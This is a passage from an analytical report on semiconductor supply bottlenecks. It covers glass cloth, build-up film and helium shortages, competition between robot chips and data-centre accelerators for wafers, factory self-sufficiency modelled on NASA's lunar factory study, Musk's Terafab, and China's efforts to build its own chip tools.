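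The first new supply therefore arrives two and a half to three years after the shortage began. Up to a year of that passed before the government approved the plan. Construction takes 14 months, and supply starts seven months after it ends. METI doesn't explain the seven-month gap, but DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) notes that new glass-cloth capacity becomes useful only once its yield has risen and customers have verified the product.

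Approval matters even more for Nittobo's rivals. Prismark's figures for early 2026 give four Taiwanese and Chinese competitors about two-fifths of the world's capacity for this kind of cloth, but Tom's Hardware puts Nittobo's share of supply at roughly 90%. The two figures may not cover the same products, but the gap suggests that the main buyers had little use for much of the rivals' capacity. A source in the South Korean circuit-board industry told ZDNet Korea that big technology companies were evaluating the rivals' cloth but still used only Nittobo's, which was much better.

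Relying on one maker also means relying on a few buildings. The new line will be at Nittobo's Fukushima No. 2 factory, where a fire in July 2020 temporarily cut output of special glass cloth, according to Bridge Report's *(3110)NITTO BOSEKI the second quarter of the Fiscal Year ending March 2021* (2020).

### What earlier shortages showed

In July 2019, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of certain photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. South Korean chipmakers drew on their stocks, and Japan issued the first licences about five weeks later. Local firms replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride within roughly a year, because they already made a less pure version. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and South Korea kept buying most of its advanced resist from Japan.

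Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. Ukraine purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion in February 2022 closed its two main plants. Prices rose more than tenfold, but fabs kept running by drawing on stocks, using less gas and recycling more of it, while producers in China and South Korea expanded. Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, credits that crisis with pushing South Korea towards local production and a wider range of suppliers.

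Hurricane Helene caused the shortest of these disruptions, but it affected the most concentrated supply. It flooded Spruce Pine in late September 2024 and stopped both quartz producers. Sibelco restarted some production about two weeks later, and makers of crucibles and wafers had months of stock.

These cases suggest that short interruptions are manageable. They are weaker evidence about rapid growth, because a six-month stock lasts only three months once consumption has doubled. Quartz and glass cloth can be stored for years, but photoresist usually expires within a year, and liquid helium begins to escape from its shipping containers after about six weeks.

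### The shortages of 2026

Helium has had the longest interruption. Attacks on Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex halted production there in early March 2026 and removed about 30% of world supply. Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Taiwanese buyers had become more dependent on one country during the same years that the neon crisis showed the danger of doing so.

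The helium shortage affected suppliers first. By late March, VAT, a Swiss maker of vacuum valves for chip tools, said the shortage was already affecting its production, according to Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). TSMC expected no significant short-term effect, and SK hynix said it had enough stock. The war also stranded about 200 special helium containers, which could take months to reposition, but Small (2026), in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*, expected chipmakers to outbid all other users for the remaining helium.

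By July the United States had become the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). But the lost supply had not returned by November, when Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that other unreactive gases would cost far more.

If chipmaking uses a fifth of the world's helium, or 38 million cubic metres a year, it could grow roughly 3.3-fold before it needed all the helium produced outside Qatar. The world produced 190 million cubic metres in 2025, and 127 million of that came from outside Qatar. Growing 3.3-fold would take more than five years at 24% a year, the fastest growth in EUV machines that ASML's plans imply up to 2028, or 21 months if the industry doubled every year. If fabs recovered 80% of their helium, they would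 need only a fifth as much new gas, and the industry could double about four times in all before reaching the same limit.

Glass cloth was still short in the autumn. Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said in August that even tripling capacity "will not be enough", according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had reportedly booked most of the company's premium cloth for the year. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, expects the shortage to last at least through 2027. Li (2026) reports in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* that in November Nittobo added another ¥20 billion to its plans and raised its fiscal 2029 capacity target to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level. That is growth of about 38% a year, faster than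 the 30% ASML plans for its EUV output.

Production capacity for build-up film is growing much more slowly. Ajinomoto has committed ¥25 billion since 2023 to raise capacity by about 50% by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. ASML's plans would increase the number of EUV machines in use by about the same percentage between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Goldman Sachs expects the shortfall in substrates that use the film to widen from around 10% in late 2026 to 42% in 2028. On these plans, fabs with enough lithography machines might make more chips than can be packaged.

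Three Chinese companies are trying to replace Ajinomoto's film. The most advanced, Huazheng, reportedly makes 3 million square metres a year and plans to double that at the end of 2026. Its film has reportedly passed reliability tests in Huawei's AI systems, but Chinese substrate makers are still validating it. Ajinomoto makes about 24 million square metres a year. If Huazheng's line is running at full capacity, either Ajinomoto's share is below 95% or much of the Chinese film goes into products that the 95% figure doesn't cover.

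### Money or caution

Materials are cheap compared with chips, which suggests that money and early orders could remove most of the delay. Nittobo's electronic-materials business had sales of ¥49.3 billion in the year to March 2026, roughly the price of one EUV machine. Its Fukushima line costs about a third as much as one of those machines. Assuming a $20 billion fab costs its owner 10% a year in interest and lost returns, 17 idle days would cost as much as the line. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to pay for spare capacity.

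The glass line in Fukushima takes 21 months from the start of work to first supply. Exyte's figures for building a fab are 38 months in America and 19 in Taiwan, so a chipmaker that ordered a fab and a glass line on the same day would rarely have to wait for the cloth. The shortage arose largely because demand grew beyond what anyone had ordered.

But suppliers have good reasons to be careful about adding capacity. In 2019 Nittobo was expanding for 5G phone networks, and that December it added about ¥5 billion of new furnaces because demand was stronger than it had expected, according to its *スペシャルガラスの国内生産設備増強に関するお知らせ* (2019). Then the orders for 5G base stations came late. Bridge Report's *(3110)NITTO BOSEKI Fiscal Year 2020* (2021) forecast no growth in operating profit for the next year, partly because of the cost of starting up a new plant in Taiwan. AI demand eventually filled the new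 capacity, according to Toyo Keizai's *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡*, but Nittobo couldn't have known that would happen when it built the furnaces.

Early in 2026, analysts still attributed Nittobo's slow expansion to fear that the AI forecasts would prove too optimistic, according to CNews' *Резко выросли цены на сверхтонкое стекловолокно, нужное для производства чипов* (2026). The company makes almost everything before customers order it, so it bears most of the loss if the orders don't come. Its annual report lists a wrong demand forecast among the main risks of new investment.

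That caution has weakened as orders have grown. In May Nittobo raised its four-year investment budget from ¥80 billion to ¥120 billion. 陳 reports in *黃仁勳曾親自拜訪的日東紡意外宣布T-glass暫不漲價* that the company also said it might ask customers to share the cost of further expansion. Competition may matter as much as money, since Prismark expects rivals to hold 45% of the world's capacity in 2028 and Nittobo risks permanently losing customers it can't supply.

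Ajinomoto is less threatened by competitors and is expanding more slowly. It has bought land for a third film plant but won't start building until 2028 or begin mass production until 2032, according to 自由財經's *Palliser點火成功？*. Lack of money can't explain that schedule, because the film's profit margin is above 50%. A film plant doesn't have to take four years either, since Taiwanese crews finish whole fabs in less than two. As a monopolist, Ajinomoto can profit from a shortage without ending it. An investment fund that bought its shares publicly demanded a price rise of more than 30%, and the company announced one of about that size.

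Much of the delay in film and cloth comes from decisions that could change if orders were guaranteed. Chipmakers can't buy approval in the same way, but they could start the process early by testing a second supplier's cloth or film while the first still has enough. This would take some test wafers and engineers' time. They have mostly not done so because a second source seems wasteful until the first runs out. An AI-run industry that planned its fabs years ahead could avoid most of this delay, while one that began with a sudden burst of orders might wait two or three years for some materials. Helium is different because its supply depends on gas fields and on plants that separate the helium from the gas.

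### What automation would change

Robots would save little labour in these plants. Nittobo's four main sites for electronic glass, two in Japan and two in Taiwan, employ about 1,450 people, some of whom make other products. Many leading-edge fabs each employ more people than that, yet these four sites supply most of the world's T-glass. About 1,200 capable robots could replace the entire staff, even if they worked at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day. Factories made more than ten times that many humanoid robots in 2025.

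Control systems already run the pumps and heaters in chemical plants, while people take samples, connect tankers, clean filters and repair leaks. A robot that did these jobs would keep people away from dangerous chemicals such as hydrogen fluoride, but it would barely increase the plant's output. An industry without human workers would still need such robots, and they would have to work in many different plants, each of which now employs only a few hundred people.

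Robots would help more with construction. Glass furnaces also wear out, and production stops during a major repair, so robot crews working around the clock could restart it sooner. Cameras and AI could also raise output if they found the cause of a flaw in the yarn before the company wove kilometres of bad cloth.

The largest gain might come from faster approval. AI could compare a new batch with thousands of earlier ones, choose the most informative tests and run several of them at once. A supplier whose first sample failed might need two more attempts instead of five. The 1,000-hour test would still take six weeks each time. If each attempt also needed two weeks of preparation and analysis, three attempts would take about six months, and six would take about a year. Chipmakers would also have to trust the AI, and after losses like TSMC's in 2019, they would probably want to see it predict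 many real failures first.

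## Whether robots and data centres compete for the same chips

Robots contain chips too, and the chips for the first few million robots would have to come from fabs that already have more orders than they can fill. Many of those orders are for accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centres. If accelerator buyers outbid robot makers, the robots that could build new fabs will arrive late.

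### The chips in a humanoid

STMicroelectronics divides a humanoid into a head that sees, sensors for balance, hands, limbs, a main processor and a power system. Each limb joint needs a chip to drive its motor and a sensor to measure its position. In a robot hand that ST helped develop, one microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) coordinates all the finger joints.

ST estimates that a typical humanoid contains about $600 worth of the kinds of chips ST sells. These include chips for sensing, motor control, communication and power, but not the main processor. Ten million robots would contain $6 billion worth of these chips, less than 1% of the world's yearly chip sales.

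| Chip in the robot | How chipmakers produce it | What it shares with accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | The most advanced processes | Leading-edge fabs |
| Working memory | Memory fabs | Wafers and cleanrooms at the same few memory makers |
| Cameras, distance and balance sensors | Older, specialised processes | Very little |
| Microcontrollers and motor drivers | Older processes | Very little |
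| Power chips | Older processes, in silicon or gallium nitride | Some capacity, since servers' power supplies use similar chips |

Robots and accelerators don't compete for advanced packaging. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that TSMC joins to the processor with a process called CoWoS. Robot processors use LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, and don't use CoWoS, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's exposure to Asian supply chains for components hits 90%* points out.

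### Nvidia's and Tesla's processors

Many robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, use Nvidia's Jetson Thor modules, each of which combines a processor and its memory on a small board. Tesla designs its own chips for its cars and its Optimus robot. The table compares Thor and Tesla's chips with the B200, an Nvidia accelerator. Speeds are in PFLOP/s, or thousand trillion operations a second, using 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's advertised speed for Thor is for 4-bit numbers and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so the table gives a quarter of that figure.

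| Processor | Process | Size of the silicon | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000 | TSMC, 3-nanometre or 4N | Not published | 128 GB LPDDR5X | 0.5 |
| Jetson T4000 | Same | Not published | 64 GB LPDDR5X | 0.3 |
| Tesla AI5 | Samsung 2-nanometre; TSMC probably 3-nanometre | About 430 mm² | Up to 192 GB LPDDR5X | Perhaps 2 |
| Nvidia B200 | TSMC 4NP | Two pieces of about 800 mm² | 192 GB HBM3E | About 4 |

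The Thor specifications come from Nvidia, and the B200 silicon and memory specifications come from Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Thor is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, but Electrek lists it under the older 4N process. Thor competes with accelerators in either case, because the B200 uses a close relative of 4N and all the main designers are moving their accelerators to the 3-nanometre process in 2026.

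The figure for AI5's size comes from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who said the chip would fit in half a reticle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor*. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 860 square millimetres. SamMobile (2026) reported in April that Samsung and TSMC would both make AI5 on 3-nanometre processes. But according to Electrek (2026), a Samsung engineer later wrote in a since-deleted post that Samsung would make its version at Taylor on its 2-nanometre process. The memory figure comes from TweakTown's *Tesla AI5 AI chip taped out in partnership with Samsung and TSMC*, which also likens AI5's performance to that of Nvidia's Hopper generation. That would be about 2 PFLOP/s if the comparison refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

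### On board or in a data centre

Some computing has to stay in the robot. A signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back, and the network and server add to that delay. A robot that has started to fall can't always wait that long for a response. A data centre could plan a repair or work out why a pump is vibrating, because the robot can wait seconds for those answers.

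Memory speed limits the size of the model a robot can run on board. A typical model has to read almost all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each small piece of its output. The T5000 can read 273 gigabytes a second. At one byte per parameter, it could read a model with 4 billion parameters 68 times a second, but it could read a model with 100 billion parameters fewer than three times a second. Nvidia claims that its coming T3000 module performs about as well as the T5000 on large models, although it does less than half as much arithmetic. This is plausible because both modules read memory at the same speed.

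In a data centre, an accelerator can read a model's parameters once and use them for many robots at the same time. It can also switch to other work while a robot is charging. But on-board computing is still improving. Crouse reports in *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available* that Boston Dynamics plans to put Thor in its Atlas robot to do computing that previously took a server. Nvidia reports that Franka Robotics ran a complete control model on board a two-armed robot. Neither example shows that a module like Thor is enough for servicing an etch chamber.

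### Ten million robots run from data centres

Binder's figure for computing is uncertain. It comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks 1 PFLOP/s is probably enough to match a human brain but considers anything from 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s plausible.

In Binder's model, a server with eight GPUs supplies 30 PFLOP/s. If each robot needs 1 PFLOP/s, one server could run 30 robots around the clock, and ten million robots would need about 333,000 servers, or 2.7 million GPUs.

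Accelerator output is usually counted in H100 equivalents, after an Nvidia GPU that does about 2 PFLOP/s. The robots need about 5 million H100 equivalents. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total for the five companies it covers. The five companies therefore shipped about 4.5 million that quarter, or 18 million a year at that rate.

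| Computing per robot | GPUs for ten million robots | Electricity for the servers | Accelerator output needed, at the rate of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 27,000 | 0.04 GW | 1 day |
| 0.1 PFLOP/s | 270,000 | 0.4 GW | 10 days |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 2.7 million | 4 GW | 3.4 months |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 27 million | 40 GW | 2.8 years |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 270 million | 400 GW | 28 years |

At the central estimate, ten million robots would take 28% of a year's accelerator output. But they would not exist before about 2030, and accelerator output is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If yearly output doubled only every two years from the end of 2025, the robots' share in late 2030 would be about 5%. If output doubled every year, their share would be below 1%.

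But at the top of the range, 100 PFLOP/s per robot, the robots alone would need twice the 200 gigawatts of AI chips that Dylan Patel thinks EUV machines could support in 2030.

### The same robots with their own processors

GPUs and on-board chips can be compared by the number of wafers they take. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 64 pieces of silicon the size of the two in a B200. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 60% of them work, which is enough for 19 GPUs. It assumes that between 5% and 35% of finished packages then fail. If 20% fail, a wafer yields about 15 or 16 GPUs, so 2.7 million GPUs take about 170,000 wafers.

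About 133 chips the size of AI5 fit on a wafer. Smaller chips are less likely to contain a defect, and at the same defect density about 76% of these would work, or roughly 100 per wafer. Ten million robots with one chip each would need about 100,000 wafers. Musk has talked of putting two chips of a later design in each Optimus, which would take about 200,000 wafers if that design were the same size. Samsung's 2-nanometre process is new, so its early yields may be much lower.

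High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, which draws on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| How ten million robots get their computing | Leading-edge wafers | Memory, as ordinary gigabytes | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
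| GPUs in data centres, 1 PFLOP/s per robot | 170,000 | 1.9 billion | Yes |
| One processor with 64 GB in each robot | 100,000 | 0.6 billion | No |
| Two processors with 128 GB each in each robot | 200,000 | 2.6 billion | No |

Moving the computing into the robots therefore has little effect on the number of leading-edge wafers needed, but it avoids the need for CoWoS packaging. Giving each robot one 64-gigabyte processor would take as much memory as 80 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. More than a billion phones are sold every year.

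Chips for ten million robots would take a small share of today's advanced logic wafers. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the GPUs for ten million robots take 28% of accelerator output, they take 3–4% of these wafers. On-board chips would take about 2% with one per robot and 4% with two.

A robot's power budget also limits its on-board computing, but not the computing it gets from data centres. A robot that needed 10 PFLOP/s would have to carry about 20 T5000 modules, which draw up to 130 watts each. Together they could use 2.6 kilowatts, more than twice the roughly 1 kilowatt that Binder allows for the whole robot. If skilled work takes that much computing, robots will have to get most of it from data centres until chips become more efficient.

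### Who outbids whom

Until recently, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the supply of accelerators more than leading-edge wafers did. In 2025 the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM. A company that couldn't package more processors would have had little use for an extra wafer of them, so robot makers could have had that wafer without reducing the supply of accelerators.

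SemiAnalysis expects AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phone makers are giving up much of that capacity because high memory prices have weakened phone sales. They could also give up capacity when robot makers need more wafers. A phone's main chip covers roughly 100 square millimetres, so ten million robots with one AI5 chip each would use as much silicon as about 43 million phone chips. But if AI does take 86% of 3-nanometre output, phone makers will have much less capacity left to give up.

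Accelerators currently earn more per wafer than robot processors. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells at a gross margin of around 80%, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. That implies a price of about $32,000, or about $500,000 for the GPUs from one wafer. The T4000 robot processor sells for $1,999 in volume, so a wafer would bring in about $200,000 if it yielded 100 of them.

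Both amounts include memory and other parts, so the comparison is rough. But a robot processor would need to cost only about $5,000 for a wafer of them to bring in as much as a wafer of B200s. That would add $3,000 to the price of a robot costing between $30,000 and $100,000. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a capable robot could do $240,000 worth of work a year, so the increase would matter little to its buyer. Today's humanoids do much less useful work, and their makers would struggle to pass on such an increase.

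A better AI would also make accelerators more valuable. On Binder's assumptions, one GPU does the thinking of 16 people who cost $70,000 a year each, so the GPUs from one wafer do about $18 million worth of office work a year. The 100 chips from another wafer would run 50 to 100 robots, which do $14–28 million worth of physical work a year but also need bodies. Neither use is clearly more valuable. Office wages would probably fall first, because software spreads faster than robots, and that would favour using wafers for robots. AI companies might still pay more for accelerators to train their next models, since wages don't limit what those models are worth to them.

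Nvidia sells chips for both robots and data centres, so it would partly decide which get priority in a shortage. Robotics brings in only about 1% of its revenue, which gives it a reason to put data-centre accelerators first. Robot makers could avoid depending on Nvidia by designing their own chips, as Tesla does, or by buying from other suppliers.

### What the memory shortage did to robots

The 2026 memory shortage shows how data centres' demand for a component can affect robot makers. Samsung moved away from making LPDDR4, an older kind of phone memory, as AI demand drew memory capacity towards more profitable products. Nvidia then brought forward its plans to discontinue four families of Jetson modules that used LPDDR4, all released in 2021 or earlier. Connect Tech, which builds products around these modules, stopped letting customers cancel or return new orders, according to CNX Software's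 *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026).

Newer modules remained available but became more expensive. In an online discussion among robot developers, *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, one participant reported rises of 50–100% across the range. Others listed alternatives from AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and several Chinese companies, though some still preferred Nvidia's software. One developer had moved lighter work to small PCs and said a price rise is much harder to absorb for two hundred robots than for one.

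Nvidia reports that the humanoid makers UBTECH and Agile Robots cut the memory their software used by up to 15 gigabytes, which let them replace 64-gigabyte modules with 32-gigabyte ones. The T3000, due in early 2027, also has 32 gigabytes, and Nvidia recommends it partly to save money while memory is expensive. Nvidia wants to sell these modules, but halving the memory per robot is plausible because developers had little reason to economise when memory was cheap.

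The shortage made robots more expensive and forced some redesigns, but there is little sign that it stopped production. Discontinued parts may be a greater danger than high prices. A robot maker can pay twice as much for a module, but if the memory inside it is no longer made, the company has to change the computer and retest the robot. For a robot that works in fabs, that could mean repeating months of trials.

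### Musk's claim

Musk expects chip suppliers to fall far short of what Tesla needs. In January 2026, he made the case to investors for Terafab, the chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build, saying he wanted to remove a "probable constraint" on Tesla's growth over the next three to four years (Jacobs, 2026, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*).

The claim looks wrong for ten million robots. TSMC and Samsung are both due to make AI5, and one chip per robot would take about 2% of the world's advanced wafers. But CBS News' *What is Elon Musk's Terafab chip project?* reports that Musk thinks Tesla could eventually make as many as 10 billion robots a year. At one AI5 each, they would need about 20 times today's output of advanced wafers, which existing suppliers couldn't provide.

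Judging by Denain and Rivière's estimates, gearbox shortages would probably limit Optimus production before processor shortages did within Musk's three-to-four-year timeframe. Tesla also wants chips for cars and data centres, and SpaceX wants them for satellites, so Musk's companies could run short of chips even if they made few robots.

### Chips for the robots that build fabs

Robots that build fabs need far fewer chips than all robots together. By the earlier estimate, about 900,000 robots could build 20 large fabs a year and make the chip tools for them. With two processors each, these robots would need 18,000 wafers. If each fab could process 20,000 wafers a month, a plausible number for a large fab, the 20 fabs would process those 18,000 wafers in less than two days.

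Fab builders could also afford to outbid accelerator buyers for those wafers. Matching the $500,000 that a wafer earns from B200s would cost $9 billion, or about 2% of the $400 billion price of 20 fabs. Samsung makes processors and memory itself and already has a team working on robots for its fabs, so it could simply set aside the chips it needed.

However, the extra chips from new fabs would take years to arrive. A fab started today would produce nothing for at least a year and a half, even in Taiwan, while an accelerator starts earning money as soon as someone plugs it in. If every company bid only for the chips it needed in the next few months, makers of fab-building robots could be outbid, even though supplying them would later leave almost everyone with more chips. A few long-term contracts would prevent this, because the robots need so few chips. The new fabs would also add few chips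 if Zeiss could not make enough mirrors, since they would then stand partly empty.

Data centres could leave these robots short of chips if each robot needed about 100 PFLOP/s. Equipping all 900,000 would then take two and a half years of accelerator output at the late-2025 rate. At Binder's price of $425,000 per server, each robot would need $1.4 million of computing to do work that costs $280,000 a year when people do it, so fab builders would probably keep hiring people. At 10 PFLOP/s, the computing would cost about $140,000 per robot and pay for itself in about six months, so the robots would be worth buying even while accelerators were scarce.

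## Whether one builder could replicate the whole supply chain

Fab builders could probably get enough chips for their robots, but they would still depend on ASML, Zeiss, Ajinomoto and thousands of other suppliers. An AI-run industry with plenty of money and robots might try to make those suppliers' products itself. It would then need to produce a much larger share of its own inputs than any chipmaker does now.

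### NASA's factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at the University of Santa Clara studied closure as part of a project on automation in space. One chapter of the team's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), describes a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed", use local rock and soil, and eventually build copies of itself. The factory would have to do almost everything without human workers, because they would be expensive and in danger there.

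The team asked whether such a factory could provide every material, part and assembly technique it needed. Engineers would check whether the factory could make each of its own parts. Where it couldn't, they would add a machine or change the design, then check the parts of any added machine in the same way. This works only if each round adds less than the one before. The factory also has to make enough of everything, which Freitas (1981) discusses as quantitative closure. A factory that can make ball bearings, but only half as many as its copies need, still has a gap.

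The factory would make its heavy parts from lunar metal, glass and cast rock. The team thought the factory could reach a closure of roughly 90–96% and import the rest from Earth. The likely imports were light but hard to make, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. Electronics was a borderline case, because the team also allowed for a 7-ton chipmaking unit in the seed that would draw about 20 kilowatts.

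That estimate is of little use for modern chips. The finest lines on chips in 1980 were a few micrometres wide, about 200 times as wide as the lines an EUV machine prints. One EUV machine weighs nearly twice as much as the whole lunar seed.

A closure percentage also depends on what counts as a part. The NASA team imagined a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another robot to complete it. This robot could "reproduce" easily, but somebody else would have done nearly all the work. A company that builds fabs by connecting finished chip tools is in a similar position.

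### Why the last few per cent matter

Suppose a group of robot-run factories makes 98% of the parts for new factories and buys the other 2%. It starts with 10 factories and could double their number every year. Outside suppliers can provide enough of these parts for 80 new factories in the first year, and their capacity grows by 25% a year.

| End of year | Factories if the group makes every part | Factories if it buys 2% as needed | Factories if it buys 2% early and stores the surplus |
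|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 6 | 640 | 564 | 640 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 869 | 1,216 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 1,251 | 1,597 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 2,324 | 2,670 |

Relying on bought parts doesn't slow growth for the first five years. After that, the suppliers' output limits growth, which falls towards 25% a year. Buying the suppliers' full output from the start and storing the surplus delays the slowdown by little more than a year.

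Raising closure from 98% to 99% would halve the number of bought parts per factory, which helps as much as doubling the suppliers' output and would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. But as long as one essential part comes from outside, growth eventually falls to the rate at which its makers expand. Long-run growth therefore depends on which parts are missing. A builder could safely rely on outside valve makers that can double their output every year, but not on a mirror maker that can't.

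### Terafab

Elon Musk's Terafab is an attempt to put several stages of chipmaking under one owner. In March 2026 he announced that Tesla and SpaceX would build it in Austin, Texas. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*, one building would hold the equipment for logic chips, memory, packaging, testing and masks (the templates that carry a chip's pattern). It would make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, about 50 times Musk's estimate of the world's current output of AI chips.

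Musk expects integration to speed up design, because engineers could make a chip, test it, revise the mask and try again without sending wafers between sites. That would save days of transport, but each wafer would still spend roughly three months in an advanced fab.

The main site is now in Grimes County, Texas. *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, August 2026) put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs for engineers, technicians and plant operators, roughly the cost and staff of one ordinary leading-edge fab. According to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, planning documents allow up to four phases, costing $55–119 billion in total.

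Work on the first phase began in October and was the largest non-residential project to start in the United States that month, according to construction data cited in Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Musk wants a smaller research fab in Austin to produce a test chip in May or June 2027, and he hopes for volume production in the second half of 2028. He put "big error bars" on that schedule, as The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* reported. The schedule allows about two years from the start of construction to volume production. TSMC, which has far more experience, took three and a half years at its first Arizona fab.

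Terafab's long-term plan would cost much more than its published budget. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that Terafab has informally given equipment makers a target of 1 million wafers a month after 2032. If a $20 billion fab can process 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, a million would take 20 to 50 such fabs, costing $400 billion to $1 trillion. About 70% of the wafers would be for memory, but Terafab has not named a partner or a process for making it.

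Terafab would combine steps that chipmakers and packaging companies already do, but it would still buy its chip tools. The suppliers include ASML, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026), and Musk's companies are also talking to about ten South Korean equipment makers. Intel is providing its manufacturing process. Musk's companies would own the fab and make robots, but other companies would make the chip tools and their components, and presumably the machine tools and most of the purified materials.

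On SpaceX's October call, an analyst asked Musk whether the company had ordered any EUV machines, and he didn't answer directly. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that its expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 already took Terafab's demand into account, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. Terafab's machines would therefore come out of the planned increases of 30% a year. Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries, but its EUV capacity for 2027 is almost fully booked, so delivering machines to Terafab sooner may delay deliveries to other chipmakers.

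The terawatt target is far beyond those plans. At Dylan Patel's ratio of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, it would take 3,500 machines, five times as many as he expects to exist in 2030.

Musk presented Tesla's Optimus robots as users of Terafab's chips, CBS News reported. He has not announced a plan for them to build or run the plant, and they would probably arrive too late to build its first phase. In October he said Tesla needed at least another year to reach its goal of 20,000 robots a week, and that he expected to solve the problems with the robots' hands by the end of 2027, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips and Optimus* (2026). For now, Terafab is a test of how quickly a newcomer can build a fab with human crews and other companies' tools.

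### China's own chip tools

China is trying to copy the part of the supply chain that Terafab buys. The government's main chip fund, the Big Fund, has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014. Only part of that money goes to toolmakers, but local governments and companies spend a great deal more.

The results vary widely by type of tool. Chinese fabs already use domestic machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing in production. Bernstein Research estimates that Chinese companies have 28% of the country's market for wafer-processing equipment in 2026 and expects 52% in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. If the market stayed the same size, their sales would grow by about 36% a year, slightly faster than ASML plans to expand its EUV output.

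China's lithography is far behind. The Shanghai company SMEE has worked on it since 2002, but *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported only in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion machines, for limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. A market share of 28% is therefore a poor measure of whether China could equip a fab by itself.

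The EUV project is at a much earlier stage. In Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), people with knowledge of the project say former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a chip by August 2026. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

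Optics are the main weakness, because the team has struggled to get mirrors like those from Zeiss. The prototype also depends on foreign parts, including components from old ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera at each desk records the work. These recordings could also help train AI systems.

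Another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source in 2026 and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. The source produces just over 15 watts, compared with the 250 watts that ASML's machines have used in volume production since 2018. The company expects to need another three to five years to make commercial sources on a large scale. Even then, a chipmaker would need mirrors, a wafer stage and a machine that makes all of them work together.

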